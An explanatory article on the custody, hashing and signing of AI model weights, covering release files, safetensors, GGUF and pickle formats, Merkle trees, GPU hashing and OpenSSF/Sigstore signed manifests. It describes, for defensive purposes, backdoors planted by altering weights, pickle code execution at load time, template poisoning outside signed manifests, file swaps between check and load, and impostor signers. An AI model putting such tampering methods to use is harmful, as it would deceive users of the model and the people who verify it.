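# Custody of AI model weights, signed manifests and the lineage of derived models

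## What a model release contains and who handles it

A trained AI model exists as computer files. Anyone who holds the files can copy, rename, alter and publish them, often without any contact with the people who trained the model. Keeping track of the files involves signatures, custody and lineage. A publisher signs a list of the files, which lets a recipient check that nothing has changed and see who signed it. Custody is the ability to use or copy a model at a given time, with responsibility for it. Lineage is the family tree of models built from earlier ones, and it is large. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on the security of a common file format, reports that Hugging Face, the biggest public site for sharing models, hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026.

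### Weights, checkpoints and releases

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Large models have billions of them, and software stores them in arrays called tensors. The weights keep changing during training, so developers save copies as they go, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A release consists of a checkpoint and the several other files needed to run it.

The file listing for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, an open model on Hugging Face, is a typical case. It has fifteen weight files ("shards") of 4 to 4.6 GB each, and an index recording which tensor sits in which shard. Around them are much smaller files:

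- a configuration file of 2 kB, which describes the architecture that the weights fit into
- a tokenizer of 28 MB, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input
- a chat template of 17 kB, which lays out a conversation in the form the model expects
- a generation file of 177 bytes with default settings for producing text, including the markers at which the model stops
- a licence, a usage policy and a model card, which is a description for human readers

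The small files in a release can affect how the model behaves. OpenAI edited the chat template and the generation settings after uploading the weights, and the settings edit added a marker at which the model should stop writing. Someone who downloaded the release before those edits would have the same checkpoint as someone who downloaded it afterwards, but could see the model behave differently.

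A release can also hold its weights more than once. The fifteen shards add up to about 65 GB, while the whole repository takes up 196 GB, almost exactly three times as much. The rest is in two other folders, which apparently hold the same model packaged for other software. In one of them, *gpt-oss-120b / original*, OpenAI split the weights into seven files.

### Open and closed weights

A model has open weights if anyone may download them, and closed weights if the developer keeps them and lets customers use the model only through a service or a restricted deployment. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* puts open-weight models at over half of commercially available models, based on data from April 2025.

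The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, states that nobody can recall model weights once they have been openly released. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can switch off the service, patch it or refuse a customer.

Some arrangements fall between open and closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with a risk assessment to determine how open each model may be. In practice, the most common of these arrangements is probably the gated download, where users must meet the publisher's conditions before downloading. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* suggests it for models that raise dual-use or commercial concerns. The gate only controls who gets a copy from that page, not what happens to the copy afterwards.

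### File formats

Most of the weight files in the examples here use safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page records that Hugging Face handed the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. According to the specification in Hugging Face's *safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is structured text listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The specification forbids gaps between tensors, so nobody can build a file that also works as another file type. Since the file contains no instructions, loading it cannot run code.

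A safetensors file is safe to open, but the model it contains may still be unsafe. An attacker who changes the weights can plant behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, a risk Google described when it launched a library for signing models in April 2025. The altered model still loads normally from safetensors.

GGUF, by contrast, puts everything in one file, which can hold the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and descriptive metadata. The llama.cpp project, which makes software for running language models on ordinary computers, introduced the format in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in The National Archives' registry of file formats. Quantized models, whose weights take fewer bits each, are usually stored in GGUF. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, has optional fields for the names of parent models and of the person who quantized the model.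 Whoever writes the file can fill in those fields or leave them blank, and the format does not check whether the entries are true.

Pickle, the old and dangerous format, is the general method for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a short program that an interpreter inside Python runs to rebuild the object, and its instructions can import a function and call it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal attack in which one instruction fetches the function that runs operating-system commands and a later one calls it with text chosen by the attacker. The command runs while the model is still loading. Python's documentation has long warned users never to load pickle data from an untrusted source.

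People still load pickle-based models despite the risk. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found such models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Scanners are of limited help. In the same study, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and users who see that many false alarms may well learn to ignore them.

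Signing a pickle file does not stop it from running code when it is loaded. The signature only identifies the signer. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that a company might enforce in addition to checking signatures.

### Making one model from another

Few people train a large model from nothing, and there are several cheaper ways to get a new one.

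Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, usually a smaller and more specialised set, which changes its weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, and it does nothing without the original model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which gives a smaller and slightly different model. Pruning removes weights, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. This doesn't require copying any weights, so people disagree about whether the resulting model counts as a derivative.

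Hugging Face lets a publisher name a model's parent in the model card. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, the site then records the relationship as "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized". The list has no entry for pruning or distillation.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing any byte gives a different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so people can check whether two files of many gigabytes are identical by comparing their 64-character digests.

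A lab can sign the file "hello" to show that the file comes from it. The lab generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It then computes a signature from the private key and the file's digest. A recipient hashes the file and uses the public key to check the signature against the resulting digest. The check fails if somebody has changed the h to a capital on the way, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

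This leaves a gap, since an impostor can generate keys too and publish them under the lab's name. A certificate closes it. It is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given party, signed by someone whom the recipient already trusts. (If that trust is misplaced, the certificate is worth nothing.)

The same calculation works on real models. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-4B / model-00001-of-00003.safetensors* page shows a digest beginning 328a91d3 for a 3.96 GB weight file from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute it. For a quantized copy of the same model, Hugging Face's *Qwen3-4B-GGUF / Qwen3-4B-Q8_0.gguf* page shows a digest beginning 8c2f07f2. Digests can show that two files are identical but not how similar they are, so nobody could tell from these two that the models are related.

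Because a release has many files, CoSAI recommends signing a manifest, which lists each file with its digest, so that one signature covers them all. A publisher can sign other statements in the same way, such as a claim that a model reached a certain score on a test. The signature ties the statement to its author but does not make it true. CoSAI says consumers should stop trusting a publisher who turns out to have lied.

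### The parties

The producer trains a model and decides whether to release it. A distributor, or hub, such as Hugging Face, stores releases and passes them on. A modifier makes a new model from somebody else's. A host runs a model on its own machines and answers requests from others. The user sends those requests or runs the model at home. A custodian is anyone who can use or copy the weights at a given time and is responsible for them, so producers, hubs, modifiers and hosts can all be custodians of the same weights at once.

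One organisation often has several of these roles. CoSAI points out that a modifier consumes one model and produces another, so it takes on a producer's duty to account for where the new model came from. Google says that training a large model, fine-tuning it and building it into an application are usually jobs for different teams and sometimes for different companies, with a hub between one stage and the next. Someone could tamper with the files at each handover.

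In a hypothetical example, a lab publishes a model, A, with open weights. A company downloads A, fine-tunes it on its customer service records, and publishes the result as model B. A volunteer who wants to run B on a laptop quantizes it and uploads the result as model C. A cloud host downloads C and sells access to it. The host's customers see a model name and a price, and may never learn of the volunteer. The lab also has a stronger model, Z, whose weights it keeps private and which it sells only as a service.

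Qwen3.8-27B is a typical example of how a model passes between parties. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published the weights in August 2026 and announced its own hosted version. At two bytes per weight, the model's 27 billion weights would take up about 54 GB. Unsloth published a quantized copy, *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*, that takes up 23.4 GB. A third account, fatymahaly, hosts what it describes as a copy of the original, also named *Qwen3.8-27B*, and lists the Qwen team as developer. The description may well be accurate, but the uploader supplied both it and the name, so a careful user would compare the copy's digests with the original's.

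### Four questions about any copy

People often ask whether a model is "authentic" or "the real one", which runs together several questions that have different answers and call for different evidence:

1. Is this the same checkpoint? The cloud host's customers might ask whether the model answering them is really C.
2. Who vouches for it? The lab may stand behind A and never have heard of C.
3. What does it derive from? C comes from B and B from A, whether or not anyone has recorded it.
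4. Who can use or copy it? For Z the lab hopes to keep the list short.

An outsider can settle the first question for A by downloading the files and comparing their digests with those the lab published. The second is also easy if the lab signed the release, but otherwise the outsider has only the name of a hub account. The third is harder. The lab can state what A derives from, and outsiders can partly check this by comparing A's weights with those of other open models, but they cannot determine the training data from the weights. As for the fourth, anyone can use or copy A, and no one can list everyone who has.

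An outsider has no files to hash for Z. Even if the lab published a digest, a customer could not tell whether the model answering a prompt has that digest. The customer can verify that a signed statement about Z comes from the lab, which partly answers the second question. The outsider can judge Z's origins only from the lab's account and any hints in the outputs. Outsiders normally have only the lab's word on who can copy Z, although special processor hardware can supply some evidence about the machines that run the weights.

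## When two checkpoints count as the same model

A copy of an open model is the same checkpoint if its digests match the publisher's. A mismatch is harder to interpret because people change a model's bytes for many innocent reasons and "the same model" can mean at least three things.

### Bytes, values and behaviour

Two files have identical bytes if they agree from the first byte to the last. Comparing digests is enough to show this.

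Two checkpoints have identical tensor values if their tensors have the same names and shapes and every number in one checkpoint equals the number at the same position in the other. The storage format doesn't matter. For example, converting a checkpoint from the 16-bit format bfloat16 to the ordinary 32-bit format doubles its size but changes no values, because every bfloat16 number also exists in the 32-bit format.

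Two releases behave identically if, after every input, they assign the same probability to every next token (a piece of text that a model reads or writes). Nobody can confirm this by running the models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different inputs of only ten tokens. Testing some prompts can prove that two models differ, but not that they are the same, and would probably miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

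If every file in two releases has identical bytes, the tensor values are identical too, and so is the behaviour, provided the same software runs both. The converse fails in several ways:

| Change | Bytes of the weight files | Tensor values | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weights into files differently | differ | same | same |
| Converting safetensors to GGUF at the same precision | differ | same, after undoing a reordering | same, up to rounding |
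| Making a 4-bit copy | differ | differ | similar |
| Reordering neurons | differ | differ | same, up to rounding |
| Merging an adapter into its base | differ | differ | nearly the same as base plus adapter |
| Editing the chat template | same | same | can differ |

### Hard cases

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository has fifteen weight files in one folder and seven in another. The two sets would have different digests even if they contained the same numbers. Digests can also differ when the weights are saved as a single file. According to the safetensors documentation on docs.rs, a program can pad the header with spaces and add free-form text, so two programs can save the same tensors in files with different digests.

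One remedy is to hash the tensor values and leave out the headers and file boundaries. The safetensors header makes this feasible because it lets software load tensors one at a time, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains. But everyone would have to write out the numbers with the same width, byte order and sequence before hashing them. *H-CRSPV* (Miao, Dai and Li, 2026) describes a release-checking system that records both a hash of the file and a hash of the tensor values in a fixed order. The prototype still relies on whoever registers a model to supply two hashes that describe the same weights.

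Converting a checkpoint to another format can change the order of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) had to allow for this in *modelDNA*, a tool for inferring a model's parent from its weights, because the usual converter from safetensors to GGUF reorders rows in some attention tensors of Llama-family models. Software that reads GGUF expects the new order, so the model works as before, but a position-by-position comparison would find different values unless it first reversed the reordering.

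A lower-precision copy fails all three tests, but its weights can be very close to its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir sampled weights from a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and from its 16-bit parent, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in exact proportion and near 0 for unrelated lists. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The 0.998 score corresponds to rounding errors of about 6% of the overall size of the weights. Many users would call the copy the same model, but it is a different checkpoint and will sometimes give different answers.

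Reordering neurons has the opposite effect: the values change and the function does not. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output, where f(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

y = 3·f(2x) + 5·f(−x)

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, with weights (2, −1) in the first layer and (3, 5) in the second. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to (−1, 2) and (5, 3), but the output is the same sum with its terms in the other order. For x = 4, both networks give 24. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have thousands of neurons, so anyone can disguise a copy this way without reducing its quality. Computers round after each addition, so a new order can alter the last digits of a result and very occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Reordering leaves some statistics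 of the weights unchanged, which helps people who trace lineage.

Merging an adapter into a model's weights can introduce rounding errors. A common kind of adapter has two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is a correction to a weight matrix W. Software can keep them separate and compute Wx + B(Ax), or merge them first and compute (W + BA)x. The two are algebraically equal, but the merged weights have to fit the storage format. In bfloat16 the next number above 1 is 1.0078125, so if the adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the merged weight rounds back to 1 and the correction is lost. Keeping the adapter separate would preserve it. As Miao and colleagues note, the recipe for a merge has to specify the rounding, the permitted range of the numbers and how adapter positions map onto the output. Two people who merge the same adapter in good faith under different rules will publish different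 digests, and quantized files built in good faith can differ in a similar way.

Changing the chat template can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI's edit to the template of *gpt-oss-120b* left the weight digests as they were, so a digest of the weights alone cannot identify a release. The manifest that CoSAI recommends covers the configuration and tokenizer files along with the weights, and the template belongs there for the same reason. The signing library documented in *model_signing.hashing*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, includes every file by default except git's own files. Users can exclude other files, which is harmless for a readme, but excluding the template would let someone change the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature.

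### Digests for very large models

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. A single processor core therefore has to hash the whole file in order, even if other cores are idle. Hashing parts of the model separately allows several cores to work at once.

CoSAI suggests a single hash across all the files for a small model, one hash per file for moderate and large models, and hashes of portions of files for the very largest. Hashing each file separately also lets users who need only one of a repository's formats check just those files.

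By default, Sigstore's library computes one SHA-256 digest per file. It can also split files into 1 GB chunks and hash those in parallel, which makes the manifest longer. The library also supports BLAKE3, a newer hash function that can process a whole file in parallel without the chunks. The signer and the verifier have to use the same settings, because the digests of a file's chunks won't match a digest of the whole file. According to the overview in Sigstore's *model_signing*, the library does not yet support hashing individual tensors, so splitting the same weights into different files produces a new manifest.

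With many chunks, it helps to arrange the digests in a Merkle tree. Each chunk has its own digest, and the tree combines these in pairs, hashing each pair to get a new digest, until only one is left, the root. For a model in four shards, s1 to s4, with H as the hash function:

```
                 root = H(d12, d34)
                /                  \
       d12 = H(d1, d2)        d34 = H(d3, d4)
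        /         \            /         \
  d1 = H(s1)  d2 = H(s2)  d3 = H(s3)  d4 = H(s4)
```

Suppose a user has the root from a trusted source and wants to check only shard 3. She doesn't need the other shards, just two more digests, d4 and d12, which can come from anyone. She hashes the shard to get d3, combines d3 with d4 to get d34, and combines d12 with d34. If the result equals the root, the shard is genuine. To pass off an altered shard, someone would have to find false values for d4 and d12 that still led to the right root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a sound hash function. If the publisher later changes shard 3, it has to recompute only d3, d34 and the root.

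Using a hash tree instead of a plain list of digests saves little for four shards, or even for 2,000 chunks of 1 GB, whose 32-byte digests take up 64 kB in total. The saving matters when the blocks are small. Cutting 2 TB into 8,192-byte blocks gives about 244 million of them, and a plain list of their digests would take up 7.8 GB. With a tree, checking one block takes 28 digests, or 896 bytes. NVIDIA supplies GPU routines for building such trees and checking single elements against the root.

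A root digest depends on the hash function, the block size, the order of the blocks and the treatment of an incomplete last block. Two people who follow different rules will get different roots from identical bytes, so a published root is of little use without the rules used to compute it.

### The cost of hashing two terabytes

A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 TB. For the speed of hashing on an ordinary processor, there is a usable estimate from Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They put the time for SHA-256 on 10,000 models of 50 GB, one after another, at 50 to 100 hours, which works out at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. (Elsewhere they allow "several minutes" for a single 100 GB model, which is considerably slower.)

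At 2 GB per second, one core needs 1,000 seconds for the whole model, or about 17 minutes. Sixteen cores working on separate chunks could finish in 63 seconds, but only if the storage can deliver 32 GB per second. If it delivers 10, the job takes 200 seconds, and adding more cores won't help. In general:

time = size ÷ the smaller of (cores × speed per core) and storage speed

This extra time matters little to someone who downloads the model once, since the download itself takes almost four and a half hours at a gigabit per second. It is more of a nuisance for a cloud host that starts new copies all day and wants to check each one.

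### Hashing on the GPU

Large models usually run on GPUs, and some systems copy weights from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the main processor. Checking the weights on the main processor would force them through a slower route. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) avoids this by hashing the model after it reaches GPU memory. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine the digests in a Merkle tree.

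A model's tensors are scattered across GPU memory, and Sentry can hash them in three ways. It can first copy them into one continuous block, but this needs as much extra memory as the model itself, so it is impossible for a model that nearly fills the GPU. It can hash them in place, which is usually fastest and took 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model. It can also compute a digest for each layer and then combine the digests. This is slower, especially for models with many small layers, but it lets a user confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

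Sentry can also replace the tree with a lattice hash, which adds the block digests together. After fine-tuning one layer, a developer can easily update the sum by subtracting the old layer's digest and adding the new one. Because addition ignores order, Sentry hashes each block together with its position so that shuffling the blocks changes the sum.

The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. According to Gan and Ghodsi's slides, hashing it with SHA3 took 26 seconds on the CPU, and the GPU was up to 269 times as fast. That implies about a tenth of a second on the GPU, or roughly 90 GB per second.

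A typical user will probably see a smaller speed-up. SHA-256 is the default in Sigstore's library, and modern processors have special instructions for it. With SHA-256, the speed-up was between 1.1 and 30 times on the same GPU and reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The baseline also used sequential hashing on a 64-core processor, and spreading chunks over those cores would have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot. A trillion-parameter model is over 600 times larger than GPT2-XL and has to be divided among many GPUs, which the tests did not cover.

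Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, propose a similar design for Intel's GPUs. For a model too large for GPU memory, their method loads one chunk, hashes it, frees the memory and moves on, then builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. They claim to cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but the section headed "Performance Results" is empty and they give no timings, so the design still needs testing. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would be over 1,000 GB per second, more than ten times the rate implied by Sentry's best result. Just moving a gigabyte from main memory to the GPU takes about 31 milliseconds at 32 GB per second, their own figure for that link.

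The two designs also depend on different assumptions. Gan and Ghodsi assume that any tampering happens before the weights reach GPU memory, and that the publisher's and user's machines can be trusted. Spoczynski and Melara distrust the host's operating system but trust the GPU, a hardware-isolated area of an Intel processor, and a secure connection between the two. That connection was not yet available when they wrote, and they list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only as features of future hardware.

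### From the disk to GPU memory

Checking a file on disk shows what it contained at that moment. The loader may read the file later, and the weights may then stay in GPU memory for weeks. Security engineers call the interval between checking something and using it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An attacker who controls the storage could supply the genuine file to the hashing program and a different one to the loader.

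Spoczynski and Melara's sample loader reads the model file to hash it, then opens the file again to load the model, so someone could swap the file between the two reads. It also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with anything, unless the caller supplies keys for checking signatures. A safer loader would read the file into memory once, then hash and load that copy. CoSAI's advice to verify again just before loading reduces the time in which someone could swap the file but doesn't eliminate it.

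Hashing in GPU memory, as Sentry does, also catches changes made in storage or on the way to the GPU, but not changes that a faulty or malicious program makes in that memory afterwards. Repeating the check helps, and Spoczynski and Melara's command-line example does so every 30 seconds. But an attacker who knows the schedule could restore the original weights in time for each check. A dishonest host can also hash a genuine copy and answer customers with another model. A remote customer therefore also needs evidence about the machine, such as a hardware-signed report of the software it is running.

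A digest computed from weights in GPU memory can differ from the publisher's even when nobody has tampered with the model. Loading software often converts weights to another precision, rearranges them for speed or divides them among GPUs, so the bytes in memory may match no published file. A 2 TB model, for example, must be divided among at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. Sentry avoids this mismatch by having the publisher hash the tensors in GPU memory too, which presumably works only if the user loads them in the same precision and layout.

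### Interpreting a match and a mismatch

A matching digest is very strong evidence that two checkpoints have identical bytes, but the user still needs a signature to know that the reference digest came from the publisher.

Mismatched digests show only that something in the files differs. Flipping one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest. Mistral's 4-bit copy had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with the unrelated model, but its digest would look as different from the parent's as from the unrelated model's. Comparing digests also can't distinguish extra spaces in a header from a deliberate backdoor. Separate digests for each file or layer can show where a change is, but not how large it is.

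A digest that changed only slightly when the weights changed slightly would help with tracing lineage, for which people do use statistical measures of similarity. But it would weaken security, because a small change to the weights may be enough to plant a backdoor, and a similarity score of 0.998 would reassure users who ought to be suspicious. Hashing tensor values in an agreed order is more promising. It would remove the false alarms caused by file splitting and header padding, but checkpoints with reordered neurons or merged adapters would still fail to match.

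Comparing bytes or tensor values requires the files, so outsiders can compare closed-weight models only by their answers. A customer who notices that the answers have changed usually cannot tell whether the developer replaced the weights or only edited the template.

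## What a signed manifest proves

Anyone who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the digest printed beside it. If the publisher instead signs a manifest of the release, users who know the publisher's identity can check the files even when they download them from a source they distrust. The main format for signed manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

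### Inside the signature file

An OMS signature is a separate file, named model.sig by default, that sits beside the model's own files. It has three layers:

```
Sigstore bundle
 ├─ verification material (a public key, or certificates,
 │                         or a certificate and a log entry)
 └─ DSSE envelope
     ├─ signature
     └─ in-toto statement (the manifest)
```

The innermost layer is the manifest, written in the format of in-toto, a project for recording how people produce software. For the hypothetical lab's open model A, it would look roughly like this, with invented and shortened digests:

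```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model-A", "digest": { "sha256": "9b1f..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "ignore_paths": [".gitattributes"]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja",     "digest": "41c7..." },
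      { "name": "config.json",             "digest": "e05a..." },
      { "name": "model-00001.safetensors", "digest": "7d32..." },
      { "name": "model-00002.safetensors", "digest": "c8f4..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json",          "digest": "0a96..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The subject is the whole model, with a root digest covering all the files. The resources are the individual files, and "ignore_paths" lists whatever the signer left out. (The readme of Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes a simpler layout in which every file is a subject.) According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches a statement to its subject by digest alone, so "model-A" is only a label.

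The middle layer, a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), keeps the statement and its signature in one file. The outer layer adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the kind of key the publisher used changes this outer layer's contents but not its structure.

Signing each file separately instead would let an attacker combine files from different releases. A user might get this year's weights with last year's chat template, and every signature would be valid. CoSAI rejects putting the signature inside the weight file because somebody would have to adapt every model format, and new formats keep appearing. It also considered richer manifest formats, such as SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, but judged that they do more than a model signature needs.

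### Signing and checking model A

To sign A, the lab runs a tool on the release folder. The tool hashes every file, builds the statement, signs it and writes model.sig. The lab then uploads model.sig with the model.

A user who downloads A gives the tool three things: the folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The tool then

1. checks that the signature fits the statement and belongs to the expected signer
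2. hashes the files in the user's folder
3. compares the results with the signed list, and fails if they differ.

Red Hat demonstrates this on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. The signed copy passes the verification command, but after someone deletes config.json, the same command reports a mismatch even though the weights are intact.

The user has to supply the signer's identity because only the user knows whom they meant to trust. Sigstore notes that verification, unlike signing, can't run with default settings.

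The signature covers only the time between signing and checking. An insider could alter a model after training but before publication, so CoSAI recommends signing it at the end of training and again on release. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends checking the signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, deploys it in an application or uses it to build another model.

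All of this assumes that the verification software works. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 of the tool fixed a bug in which the command-line program could fail a model but still report that verification had passed and exit with a success code. An automated pipeline that relied on the exit code would have accepted a tampered model.

### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS works with several kinds of key. The simplest is a bare key pair, which the lab generates once and uses for years. Users have to get the public key from a source they trust. A company certificate makes this easier, because a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the company, but the lab still has to protect the private key.

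Sigstore removes the long-lived key. When the lab signs A with it, the process goes as follows:

1. The lab's computer generates a new key pair.
2. An employee logs in through Google, GitHub, Microsoft or another identity provider, which issues a token confirming who logged in.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
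4. The computer signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor. Nobody needs the private key again.

A user may check the signature years after the certificate has expired. The log entry shows that the lab signed while the certificate was valid, and the bundle contains the proof.

The identity can also belong to an automated process. For a model signed by GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts, the certificate identifies the repository, the script and the branch. Signing with this identity is probably safer than signing with an employee's email address, since the lab can require a second person to review changes to the script.

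| Method | What the user needs beforehand | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The lab's public key | The private key |
| Company certificate | The authority's root certificate and a way to recognise the lab's own | The private key, or a certificate issued by mistake |
| Sigstore | The signer's identity and login provider, and Sigstore's root keys | The signer's login, control of the build script, or control of Sigstore |

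### The transparency log

Rekor is an append-only log that anyone can read. A Merkle tree over the entries lets a user confirm that a signature is in the log without downloading all of it, and lets observers detect a deleted or altered entry.

The log cannot stop a thief from signing a model in the lab's name, but the thief has to leave a public record for the signature to pass, because a standard check rejects a Sigstore signature that has no log entry. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it. A lab that releases ten models a year could easily spot an eleventh entry if someone checked the log. Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity and is developing a program to do it.

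A public log is less attractive for closed weights. The lab might want to sign model Z so that its own staff can check each copy, but public entries would reveal when it signed something and under which identity. It can run a private Sigstore service instead. Outsiders then can't watch for unexpected signatures, though without the files they couldn't have checked the digests even with a public log.

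### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI divides signed claims about models into three kinds, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model. A generic property claim attributes some property to the model, such as a test score.

A valid signature shows who made each of these claims, but not whether the claims are true. If the lab signed a statement that A scored 90% on a safety test when it scored 60%, the signature would still be valid, but the lab could not plausibly deny making the statement later. The resulting loss of trust is a real deterrent for a company that plans to release more models, but a weak one for an anonymous account that can return under a new name.

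CoSAI is less careful when it writes that consumers can believe what a validly signed attestation contains, which is true only if the signer is honest and competent. It also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That is hard to believe, since a signature on a harmful model would make it easier to prove who released it.

The three kinds of claim also differ in how easily a user can check them. Anyone with the files can check an integrity claim by hashing them. To check a property claim, a user has to rerun the test, which is possible for open weights if the test is public. Provenance claims are usually the hardest to check, because few people could retrain a large model even if the lab published all the data. Sigstore's statement that users can check claims for themselves rather than trust the trainer is therefore fully true only of integrity claims.

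As of version 1.1.1, the OMS tool signs only integrity claims, though support for model cards and other metadata is planned. A passing check therefore establishes that nobody has changed the files since they were signed (integrity) and that the signer controlled the expected key or login (authenticity). It is not evidence of how the model was made or whether it is safe. If an employee poisons A's training data and the lab signs the resulting model without noticing, every check will pass. Red Hat lists preventing data poisoning as a benefit of signing, but that can only apply to tampering after the signature.

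The same limit applies when somebody signs a model that someone else made. The NGC Catalog, NVIDIA's model hub, shows a "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that it published those files, but users have to trust that NVIDIA started from Meta's genuine weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes this point about quantized copies, whose publishers can sign a backdoored file as validly as a faithful one.

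### Files outside the manifest

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) showed that an attacker could change what users see by altering the templates, settings and wrapper code around a model without changing its weights. Signing only part of the release made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

The defence is to sign the whole bundle, including templates and settings. An attacker could still sign an altered bundle under another name, so the user must also check who signed it.

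Both the signer and the verifier can weaken this protection. Since version 1.1.0, the tool has recorded any files the signer excludes in the signature, and it can skip the same files automatically during verification. A careful user would read that list, because verification does not check the files on it. The same version gave the verifier an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes beside the model, but dangerous if the loading software reads a file that an attacker has added.

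Some of the relevant code may not be in the release. A company that builds a chatbot on A usually writes its own prompts and output formatting, which the lab's signature cannot cover. The company would have to sign those itself.

### Stolen keys

A thief with the lab's long-lived private key can sign any model as the lab until users stop trusting the key. If users reject the key outright, they also reject every genuine release the lab signed with it. To keep the older releases, users need independent evidence of when each signature was made, because the thief can backdate new signatures.

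The usual defence is to keep the key in a hardware device that signs on request but never reveals it. The OMS tool supports such devices. An attacker who controls the attached computer could still make the device sign, but would lose that ability once the lab regained control.

Sigstore leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, so the attacker would go after the login or the build script. The defences are the usual ones for important accounts, such as a physical security key at login, plus monitoring the log.

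In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but better protection of the key would not have helped. The attack better supports CoSAI's advice to sign early in production and to record how each model was made.

### Old versions with valid signatures

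Suppose the lab finds a serious flaw in A and releases a corrected version. A malicious or neglected mirror can keep serving the old version with its original signature, and the check will pass because the lab did sign those files. Sigstore signatures are designed to stay valid after the certificate expires, because otherwise nobody could check a model more than a short while after its release.

A single signature can't show whether a newer one exists. Users can protect themselves by recording the root digest of the version they want and rejecting anything else, but they would then miss later corrections unless they followed the lab's announcements. The lab can also publish a signed list of current versions with an expiry date, so that an attacker could replay an old list only until it expired. The Update Framework (TUF) protects software updates in this way, and Sigstore uses TUF to distribute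 its own root keys.

### A valid signature from the wrong publisher

Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts that imitated the names of known organisations. An impostor could sign the uploads to such an account, and the check would succeed for a user who copied the expected identity from the impostor's page.

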